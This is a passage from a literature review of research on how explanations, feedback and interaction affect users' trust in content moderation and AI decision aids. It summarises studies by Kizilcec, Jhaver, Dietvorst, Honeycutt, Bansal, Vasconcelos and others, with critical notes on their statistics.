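Disappointed students who saw only the description trusted the system as much as everyone else did. Those who also saw the individual grades trusted it less than disappointed students who saw only the one-sentence message. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused people, since students who saw them rated their own understanding lower. The figures may also have drawn attention away from the fair procedure and back to the disappointing result.

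The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the averages suggest. Kizilcec compared disappointed students with satisfied ones under each message, but did not directly compare disappointed students across messages. If about half of each group were disappointed, the gain of 0.70 from the description has a margin of error of about 0.8, so the true gain could be zero. The later fall of 0.95 is a little more certain because its margin is similar. One of the four questions also asked about understanding, which a description can improve without increasing trust in the system.

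Nobody knew the correct grades, so the experiment couldn't test calibration. Among students who read the description alone, trust was unrelated to how far the grade fell below their own estimate. The description would have reassured both a student whose peers had graded her unfairly and one who had overrated a poor essay. But it did give students a real reason for trust, because earlier research had found that this kind of adjustment made peer grades 30% more accurate. The one-sentence message was misleading because it left out the adjustment.

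The result applies only partly to moderation. People who lose a post resemble Kizilcec's disappointed students, and few of the 907 Reddit users surveyed thought they deserved the removal. An explanation of the procedure that sounds fair may well make the decision easier for them to accept. But "more detail" would mean something different on a social network. In Kizilcec's experiment, it was evidence that graders disagreed. The nearest equivalent in moderation would be telling users how each reviewer voted, or that the classifier gave the post a 62% chance of being a threat. Quoting the offending sentence is a different kind of detail, and Kizilcec's results give no reason to think it would reduce trust.

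Reassurance can also deter people from making justified appeals. Quoting the sentence at issue helps them see when the platform has made a mistake, which may lower their trust, but in these cases lower trust is better calibrated.

### What explained users do next

Questionnaires don't show whether people behave differently after an explanation. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined this in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, using 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted removal explanations by topic and found that many taught users the norms of the community. They then modeled statistically how explanations related to whether users posted again and whether moderators removed their later posts. According to the abstract, as reproduced in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, users who received explanations had lower odds of a future removal. Explanations from human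 moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

*The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, a blog post about the study, reports that explanations could discourage some users from posting again, a drawback for platforms that want activity. Users stayed active when moderators removed their posts without telling them, as long as they didn't notice. A platform could therefore keep its activity figures up by hiding removals from users, so activity is a poor measure of fair treatment.

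Moderators chose which removals to explain, which is a second possible cause of the lower odds of removal. In a made-up example, moderators remove posts from 100 newcomers who misread a rule and 100 spammers. Whether or not they explain, they will later remove another post from 20% of the newcomers and 60% of the spammers. If they explain the first removal to 80 newcomers and 20 spammers, 28% of the users who got an explanation will lose another post, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Explanations would seem to cut the rate almost in half, even though they had no effect.

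Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the data, such as a user's posting history or the size of the community, but not for a moderator's hunch that someone means well. The result can also be distorted if explanations drive away users who resent the rules, because the users who stay will have fewer posts removed even if none of them learned anything.

Later studies reached similar results with similar weaknesses. Warrington College of Business describes research by Qiu and a coauthor on about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that earned more upvotes, and both changes were larger when they received explanations or guidelines. Removal alone may account for much of the improvement. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) followed users of Reddit's ChangeMyView community before and after moderators removed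 a comment. Users broke fewer rules, wrote less toxic comments and took part more. The reduction in rule-breaking also appeared when the researchers used a second method, based on delays in feedback, but they did not claim that removal caused the other improvements. To measure the effect of explanations on conduct, a study therefore has to compare explained removals with unexplained ones, because a comparison with no removal would mix the effects of removal and explanation.

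Reddit moderators often explain their decisions in public, where other users can read them. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) matched users who had commented in discussions where a moderator explained a removal in June 2022 with similar users who hadn't. Over the next six months, these bystanders posted and interacted more, but the quality of their posts did not significantly improve. This differs from Qiu's finding that users also learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

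The bystander study had no record of what people viewed, so the researchers assumed that anyone who commented in a discussion had seen the explanation. The bystanders had also seen a removal, while the comparison group may have seen neither. The extra posting could come from the removal, the explanation, or some difference between the groups that the matching missed.

Moderators also word their explanations differently. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances in their Reddit data, and 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. For routine violations, elaborate explanations and direct personal address were associated with less repeat offending. For serious violations, these could backfire, while messages that appealed to helpfulness towards others or conveyed strong feeling became more effective. However, moderators may write the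 longest messages to users who already cause the most trouble, so the length may not be what led those users to reoffend.

### What users and moderation professionals find missing

Even a clear explanation won't persuade people who think the platform has misread its own rules. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. About 60% of their judgments were that the post did not violate Facebook's standards, and 71% were that it did not need moderation.

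The posts came from people who answered a survey about deleted content, so they are probably not typical of everything Facebook removes. The annotators may also have shared the posters' political views. Still, the annotators read the same published standards as Facebook and reached a different answer. A notice that only named the standard would not have told the poster where the two readings differed.

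Magdy and colleagues also describe a study in which Awwad and Toyama interviewed 19 Palestinian social media users and found that activists were often confused about why a platform had removed their posts or suspended their accounts. In a separate study, Elmimouni and colleagues found that the reasons activists suspected differed widely from the reasons platforms officially gave. If users believe the real reason is political, a polished official reason may make them more suspicious. Specific facts could help, because users could check them against the post.

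IRIS's *Complaints about content moderation procedures on social media* (2024) analysed 449 complaints about moderation on a Brazilian consumer website, and 54% concerned the procedures for removing posts or suspending accounts. People who write to a complaints site are unusually dissatisfied, so this figure is better evidence of what bothers them than of how common the problem is.

For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in technology companies and civil society. They agreed that good moderation is transparent, but also principled, consistent, contextual, proactive and accountable. Blackwell concludes that companies fail to meet these standards, partly because they underinvest in safety and write vague policies meant to apply worldwide.

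This matters because a removal notice can only be as clear as the rule behind it. If two moderators would read "threatening content" differently, quoting the offending sentence won't tell the user how to follow the rule next time. Blackwell also notes that a typical commercial moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and decides each one in seconds. That leaves time to pick a category from a menu, but not to explain why it applies. Many users first learn of a rule when they break it, so the removal notice may be the only explanation of the rule they ever read.

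### Do detailed reasons help people evade detection?

Platforms have a reason to keep notices vague, because a spammer who learns which phrase triggered a removal can change it and post again. But vague notices did not prevent evasion during the 2021 conflict, and they may have fed the resentment behind it. Some Arabic speakers wrote with an old form of the script that leaves out the dots on letters, because Facebook's systems could not read it. Magdy and colleagues link this to anger over perceived censorship. At the time, many activists were complaining that they couldn't understand Facebook's reasons.

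A determined evader needs very little explanation, because each removal gives him information. If one sentence in a ten-sentence post triggers the filter, he can find it in at most four attempts by reposting half of the text and repeatedly halving whichever part contains the sentence. This assumes that the platform treats each version the same way and doesn't ban him. Quoting the sentence spares him those attempts, but it helps an honest user much more, since she is unlikely to experiment with the filter and may just give up.

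The value of secrecy also depends on which detail the platform reveals. For many ordinary rules, a user who changes a post to get past the filter also ends up obeying the rule. If someone learns that a title must describe its link and writes a better title, they have done what the moderators wanted. With hate speech, a user can get past the filter by swapping a slur for a code word, but the post is still harmful. Article 17 allows for some of this difference. It requires the facts and the ground for a decision, but a platform can provide both without publishing its word list or the score at which its classifier removes a post. The Act also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, roughly what most people call spam.

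Secrecy protected a bad rule at Facebook. Magdy and colleagues report that in July 2024 the company disclosed that it had banned posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr". It lifted the ban except for posts that broke its standards in other ways. If the notices had identified the word, some users would have respelled it to get around the ban, but others could have pointed out much earlier that the word has innocent uses.

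The Reddit studies can't show how often explanations lead users to evade the rules, because successful evasion looks like good behaviour in their data. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert counted later removals, which leave out any violation that moderators didn't notice. Zhou and colleagues' compliance score has the same weakness, because a user who switches to coded insults, keeps posting and never gets caught scores close to 1. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether users who receive explanations follow the rules or get around them. The rise in upvotes that Qiu found is somewhat better evidence of learning, though a community that enjoys coded insults may upvote those too.

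A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to receive a notice that names the rule, one that also quotes the passage, or one that adds the signal the classifier used. Independent reviewers would then read a sample of each group's later posts, including those the platform left up, without knowing which notice the author had received. If quoting the passage mainly helps people evade the filter, reviewers will find more violations among the posts left up, even as the platform removes fewer posts.

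## Letting users correct, question or adjust the system

Someone who thinks a platform has misread her post may want a clearer notice, but she may also want to reverse the decision, help prevent similar mistakes, or ask why it happened. If she can adjust the output, the result changes immediately in her own case. If she corrects the model's answer or marks the words that matter, its developers may use her feedback to improve later answers. Asking questions doesn't change the system, but it helps her understand it.

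Each of these could move trust in either direction:

| What the user does | What could raise trust | What could lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the output | A sense of control, and the chance to fix a bad result | Noticing how often results need fixing |
| Gives feedback to the model | A sense of agency, and seeing the system improve | Time spent on its errors, or corrections that change nothing |
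| Asks questions | A better understanding of how the system works | Finding that its reasons are weak |

Interaction could also help users tell right outputs from wrong ones, which matters more than trust alone. Few experiments on interaction were designed to measure this, but some include enough data on accuracy to check whether it helped.

### Small adjustments to a forecast

People often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use one. Participants saw nine facts about each of several high school students and predicted the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. They could use forecasts from a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More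 accurate forecasts earned them a larger bonus.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory made forecasts for 20 students. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged ones, 32% chose the model. When they could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% chose it.

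A second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied the size of the permitted change:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the model than those who couldn't adjust them. This allowance gave them almost no power over the result, since it could change a forecast's error by at most 2 percentiles and the model was off by 17.5. They didn't even use all of it, so being allowed to adjust the forecasts seems to have mattered more than the adjustments themselves.

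The effect also occurs with human forecasters. In a supplementary experiment, permission to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. Beliefs about machines are therefore not needed to explain the effect.

Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't, but not because they spotted its mistakes. In a third experiment, 818 online participants made ten forecasts by a method that the researchers assigned. They then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. The average errors in the second round were:

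- 17.90 percentiles for people who adjusted the model by up to 10
- 18.20 for people who used the model unchanged
- 20.25 for people who adjusted the model freely
- 24.50 for people who used only their own forecasts

Limited changes left the error about the same as the model's (the difference of 0.30 could be due to chance), and free changes were associated with larger errors. If people had known which forecasts were wrong, their changes would have clearly reduced the error. People chose their own method for this round, so the groups may have differed in skill. But when the researchers compared people by the options they had been assigned, those who could make only limited changes again did better than those who could change forecasts freely. Participants were also not told how individual students had actually done, so they could not learn which of their changes had helped.

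Accuracy therefore improved because more people used the model instead of their own, worse forecasts. As a rough illustration, suppose that people are off by 18 percentiles if they use the model and by 24.5 if they don't. If the share using the model rises from 32% to 76%, the average error falls from 22.4 to 19.6. If the model were instead off by 30, the same rise would increase the average error from 26.3 to 28.7. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less willing to use a much worse model, but people would not learn that the model was worse just from being able to adjust it.

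In the third experiment, participants who had been able to adjust the model were also more satisfied with the process and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. Control may not fully explain this difference, because the participants who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen their own judgment perform badly.

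### Correcting the model's mistakes

Asking people to correct a system can reduce their trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 online participants 90 images in three rounds. The researchers had prepared boxes marking the human faces by hand, with mistakes in 18 of the images, and presented them as a system's output.

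One group only reported whether the system was right or wrong about each image. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Between rounds, this group waited 45 seconds while the system supposedly learned from its corrections. Within each group, some participants saw accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and the rest saw it stay at 80%.

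People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, although both groups saw the same number of errors. The difference in trust was moderate, about 0.45 standard deviations. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected a visible improvement to raise trust among people who gave feedback. Participants noticed when the system improved, but the researchers found no sign that this made up for the lower trust. With only about 25 people in each combination, they could easily have missed a partial recovery. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

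The two groups also differed in that only the people who drew boxes believed that the system was learning and had to wait for it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these influences by independently varying whether people drew boxes and whether they believed that the system was updating. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

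Neither factor had a significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy. The only significant effect of drawing boxes was that people thought the system had changed for the worse. The abstract still describes a loss of trust, which fits the 2020 experiment better than the expanded one. With 107 people, the new analysis would miss an effect as large as the earlier one about a third of the time, so it doesn't refute the 2020 result. It also isn't an independent replication, because it reused participants from 2020 in two of its four groups.

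In two other experiments from 2020, feedback raised trust in a weak model but not in a strong one. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked people to imagine sorting their boss's emails into hockey and baseball with help from a model. Each experiment had 180 participants, who reviewed 20 emails. Some saw an explanation highlighting the three words that most influenced the model. The researchers separately varied the feedback participants could give: none, the correct label, or three words the model should use.

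The first experiment used a weak model that got 15 of the 20 emails right. Both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration, while explanations lowered trust and increased frustration. Among people who saw explanations but couldn't respond, 73% agreed that they would find the model frustrating, compared with 23% of those who suggested words without seeing an explanation. The loss of trust may have been justified, because the highlighted words often looked irrelevant and exposed the model's poor reasoning.

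The second experiment used a strong model that got 18 of the 20 right. Frustration was lower overall, and neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected it. But people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that designers should offer the two together. With the weak model, though, people were happiest when they could give feedback and saw no explanation. A company that wanted only to raise trust could use this result to justify hiding a weak model's reasoning.

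These experiments don't show that feedback helped people recognise errors, because participants could already recognise them. In the first email experiment, participants gave the right label 91% of the time and the wrong one 1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded anyone who often failed to tell whether the system was right about an image. Their 2020 experiment does give some evidence about calibration, because participants estimated the system's accuracy and the researchers knew the true figure. The researchers report that people who made corrections underestimated it.

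### Control over the result and work on the errors

Several differences could explain why adjusting forecasts made a model more attractive while correcting a face detector's boxes did not. The detector's errors are obvious, and drawing a new box confirms them. Someone who raises a student's forecast from the 60th to the 65th percentile doesn't know whether the model was wrong, so the change can feel like an improvement without lowering their opinion of the model.

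People who adjusted forecasts also stood to benefit themselves, because the adjustments counted towards their bonus, and they could leave a forecast alone. In the face experiment, participants had to correct every error, and the supposed benefit went to a future version of the system. The studies also measured different outcomes. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly recorded whether people chose to use the model, while Honeycutt and colleagues asked people to rate it. A person can think poorly of a system and still prefer using it to working alone if they can overrule it.

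Feedback raised trust in the weak email model but not in the face detector, even though people corrected obvious errors in both. This difference is harder to explain, but the timing of the promised improvement may be part of the reason. The email participants heard that the model would learn from their feedback after the review, and then said whether they would trust it to sort their boss's emails, so they may have been thinking of the improved version. The people correcting faces believed that the system had already learned from them twice, and they rated how reliably it performed.

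Another result from the email study fits this explanation. Among people who used the weak model, those who suggested words rated it less accurate than those who gave no feedback, much as in the 2020 face experiment. Yet they trusted it more and expected it to improve more. Correcting a system may lower people's opinion of its current performance while raising their hopes for the next version. Neither team varied the timing, so this remains a guess.

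Another explanation, proposed by Honeycutt and colleagues in 2026, is that feedback hurts when there is one right answer but not when the answer is partly a matter of opinion. They tested a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also rewrote the list. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so rewriting the list may feel more like teaching the system than correcting its mistakes.

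They ran this experiment with 144 online workers and repeated it with 94 computing students. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either sample. All three groups thought the system became more accurate over time, although it was right 80% of the time in every round. In the face experiment, people had thought the system was getting worse, though its accuracy was also constant.

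The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment, and that the text system also gave more explanation than the face detector. People who gave no feedback on the text system also thought it was improving, so the freedom to shape it can't be the reason they thought so. They may have got used to the word lists. People's opinions of both systems changed over time although the systems' reliability did not, so using a system for longer did not calibrate their trust.

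### Asking the system questions

Conversation seems a natural way to explain an AI's decisions, because people have different questions. One loan officer may want to know which facts counted against an applicant, while another wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the result. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) For each of ten applicants, participants read 11 facts and gave an answer, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

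One group saw only the prediction. The others could also use five kinds of explanation:

- how a given fact affects the AI's predictions in general
- which facts mattered most for this applicant
- the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- what the AI would predict for an altered profile
- the sequence of steps that led to the prediction

A dashboard presented the five tools under separate tabs. A scripted chatbot offered them through buttons and menus. A second scripted chatbot also compared the explanation with the three facts the participant had relied on, to prompt them to think again. The last version used GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to answer freely typed questions using the same five tools.

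Because participants answered before seeing the advice, the researchers could calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

| What participants could use | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 minutes |
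| Scripted chatbot | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chatbot with comparisons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 minutes |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the prediction kept their correct answers more than half of the time, compared with about one time in nine for people who used the GPT-4 chatbot. Only the scripted chatbot without comparisons made people significantly more likely to switch to correct advice than the prediction alone did. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and in every group it was below the 70% that participants would have reached by always accepting the prediction.

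The tests of understanding by He and colleagues don't support the claim in their abstract that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. The researchers also compared the three facts each participant relied on with the facts that mattered most to the AI. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot matched the AI less well than people with any other kind of explanation, although this test is imperfect because someone can understand what the AI relies on and disagree with it. They also write in the abstract that conversation improved trust over the dashboard, but they describe that improvement as limited.

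The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, where people think they understand something better than they do. A fluent answer to a user's own question could easily have that effect. All five tools describe how the AI reached its prediction, but not whether the prediction is right. To find a mistake, the user has to recognize a bad reason, which takes knowledge about lending that most participants probably lacked. The chatbot that made people compare the AI's reasons with their own did not prevent the problem.

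The dashboard alone roughly halved RSR, so conversation did not cause all of the overreliance. The further fall with GPT-4 was significant, but that evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. A newer model might explain the tools' results more accurately, or it might make weak reasons sound even more convincing.

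### Moderators who reply instead of deleting

In content moderation, "interactive" can also mean that the moderator talks to the user. In an article for the University of Vienna, Barr describes a survey of 572 Austrian internet users aged 18 to 69. Participants judged randomly assigned scenarios in which a comment contained insults or misinformation and a human or an AI moderated it, with or without an explanation. The moderator either deleted the comment or chose a more interactive response: a warning label, a reminder of the guidelines, or counterspeech (a public reply that disputes the comment).

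Participants generally preferred deletion for insults and interactive methods, such as counterspeech, for misinformation. This makes sense because a reply can correct a false claim but can't do much about an insult. Participants' attitudes to censorship and their political identity also affected which methods they preferred. They trusted human moderators more than AI, whereas Molina and Sundar's participants trusted both equally.

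The preference for interaction may partly be a preference for milder measures. A reminder or a reply can leave the comment in place, so a participant who dislikes censorship has reason to choose counterspeech over deletion even if they don't care about dialogue. The commenter may learn more from a reply than from a deletion, but she still has no say in the decision and can't correct the moderator. The survey recorded preferences about hypothetical comments, so it can't show whether interactive moderation helps people recognise misinformation or wrong decisions.

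### When the system ignores the feedback

Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 1995 study of human decision-making teams in which members trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. Users might react the same way to a company that adds a feedback button to its AI system but never reads the feedback.

But users may not notice when a system doesn't use their feedback. In both the face and email experiments, the systems used no feedback during the session, yet the weak email model still gained trust. In the 2026 face experiment, people who believed that the system was updating slightly agreed, on average, that it used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7). People may expect a system to improve even if they gave no feedback. Among those who gave none to the weak email model, 47% thought it would do better on the next set of emails, and some explained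 that it would learn from its own mistakes.

A feedback button can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy, as it did in Molina and Sundar's moderation experiment, where the decision was already set. The sessions with faces and emails lasted less than half an hour on average. Over months, users would have more chances to notice the same error coming back. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people became frustrated when they couldn't see what their feedback had changed.

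Using the feedback would have justified some of the added trust. After their experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues retrained the email models separately on each participant's feedback and measured the average result:

| | Before feedback | After 20 labels | After suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong model | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The weak model had learned from only 16 emails, so 20 more labels more than doubled its training data, while the same 20 labels added only a tenth to the strong model's 200. A platform's moderation model may have learned from millions of posts. Even if its engineers use every correction, a user will see no effect from her own and won't be able to tell whether it was used or ignored.

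An invitation to "help improve our system" is a poor substitute for an appeal. If a platform mistakes a user's joke for a threat and removes it, an appeal can restore her post and show her that someone acted on her objection. Feedback to the model might spare other people the same mistake, but it won't restore her post. A platform that offers both should tell her which one she is using and, later, what came of it.

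## Explanations shown to people who decide with AI advice

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who could use five explanation tools decided no more accurately than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Most research on explanations uses a simpler setting, in which a participant sees a case, such as a product review or a defendant's record, with the AI's recommendation and one fixed explanation, and then makes the final decision. The explanation usually highlights the words in a text that most influenced the model, or shows how much weight the model gave each fact in a table. Some researchers instead write out an argument for the recommended answer.

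Explanations are meant to help people follow good reasons and notice bad ones. In early experiments, people given AI advice with explanations decided more accurately than people working alone, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI was also more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so the improvement doesn't show that they could tell which ones to accept. A harder test is whether people and an AI of about equal accuracy decide better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

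### Highlighted words and written arguments

Bansal and colleagues ran this harder test with 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 logic questions like those in American law school admissions tests. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right, close to people's accuracy without it. About 100 people completed each version of each task, and they learned the right answer after every case.

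Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and one group saw only these. Other groups also saw reasons for the AI's top answer, for its top two answers, or for one or two answers depending on its confidence. For the reviews, the reasons were highlighted phrases, which software selected in most versions and a researcher picked by hand in one. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for every answer, including the wrong ones.

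The AI's advice improved accuracy, but the explanations added no measurable benefit. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the top answer were right 88% of the time. Judging by the spread of scores, the true effect of the highlights probably lies between a loss of 2.5 percentage points and a gain of half a point. The explanations gave no significant benefit on the book reviews or logic questions either.

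On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's top answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This change was not visible in overall accuracy. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those cancels a loss of about five points on the other eight.

On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the top answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became wary of the AI because most people could easily spot its mistakes on these reviews. All of these results for wrong advice come from only eight reviews in each review task and seven logic questions, so one or two odd items could have changed them.

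Showing reasons for both answers when the AI was unsure made people agree with it less often but did not improve their accuracy. The AI got about 18 of its 25 least confident beer reviews right, so disagreeing more often helped little unless people could tell which ones it got wrong.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among those who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them for this purpose. More people (9%) used the highlights to skim the text. Participants also liked explanations that didn't help them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

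The AI in this experiment was weak by current standards, but the logic questions are still relevant. In 2020 the researchers found no software that could write reasonable arguments for the answers, so they wrote the arguments by hand. Current language models can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer in seconds. More recently, He and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4, where people gave up right answers more often when they had explanations.

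### A model simple enough to show in full

Highlighted words reveal only a little about a complicated model, so some researchers prefer a model simple enough for users to see all of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this approach with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

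The model predicted an apartment's price by multiplying each of its features by a fixed amount and adding the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in how people used the model on those apartments had to come from its presentation.

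People who saw the two-fact model in full became better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, even though copying the model's prices would have made participants more accurate.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's predicted price was far too high, with the bathrooms alone adding more than a million dollars. Participants who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom had enough information to catch the mistake. Yet in three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's workings corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction.

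The exception was an experiment in which participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that looking at each apartment first had helped people notice the odd ones, and that the model's numbers had otherwise distracted them. In the last experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model's price less if they saw its workings, by about 0.37 standard deviations. With the warning, this difference vanished for that apartment and shrank to 0.16 for a second, even stranger one, which may be chance.

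This kind of model is decades old, so newer AI does little to make the result outdated. The experiments show that someone can understand how a model works and still miss an obvious mistake. The researchers chose the odd apartments because the model fails on them, so the experiments don't measure how often a visible model would mislead people in practice.

### Explanations that carry no information

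If people seldom use an explanation to check the AI, merely seeing one may be enough to raise their trust. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), with 30 people who used an app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. The mother disliked salad, but the app recommended one for lunch.

Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones that described what the app calculated and how certain it was. The other ten saw sentences that sounded like reasons but contained almost no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

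| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Even with groups this small, chance alone would rarely produce the gap in trust between no explanation and an empty one. The difference in salad choices is less certain, because a gap that large would appear about 9% of the time if the explanations had no effect. The empty explanations also had some content. One promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the reason given for it.

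Explanations can also reduce trust when they make little sense to people. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants likewise lost trust in an email model when the words it highlighted looked irrelevant. People seem to trust a system more when its reasons sound sensible, but this is a poor guide to accuracy if a model can reach correct answers for reasons that seem strange and wrong answers for reasons that seem natural.

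### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think these disappointing results come partly from the choice of tasks. Reading the AI's explanation of its answer about a passage can take as long as answering the question without help. If checking an explanation saves no work, people may sensibly skip it. On this view, people choose whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, so researchers can change overreliance by changing either.

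They describe this choice in words, but a simple version fits in one line. Let q be the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, V the value of a right answer to her, and C the expected cost of checking, including any work needed to replace a wrong answer. If someone who checks always ends up with the right answer, checking is worthwhile when:

(1 − q) · V > C

The left side is the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by what the user would lose by accepting a wrong answer.

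The researchers tested their account with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one that was reachable from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its supposed path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Others got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The researchers also varied the size of the maze and, in one study, the bonus for a right answer.

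In an example with made-up times, a participant earns 50 cents for each right answer and believes the AI is right 80% of the time. Checking gains her 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. The studies paid about $12 an hour, so suppose she values a minute at 20 cents. Solving a large maze takes her a minute, which is worth more to her than the 10 cents, so she accepts the AI's answer.

Now the screen shows her the path. Tracing it takes nine seconds, or 3 cents. One time in five it crosses a wall and she has to solve the maze after all, which adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 cents on average. Checking now costs 7 cents and gains 10, so she checks. The same calculation for other cases gives:

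| Maze | What she sees | Time to check or solve | Expected cost | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Answer only | 6 seconds to solve | 2 cents | Yes |
| Small | Path drawn on the maze | 3 seconds to trace | 1.4 cents | Yes |
| Large | Answer only | 60 seconds to solve | 20 cents | No |
| Large | Written directions | 45 seconds to follow | 19 cents | No |
| Large | Path drawn on the maze | 9 seconds to trace | 7 cents | Yes |

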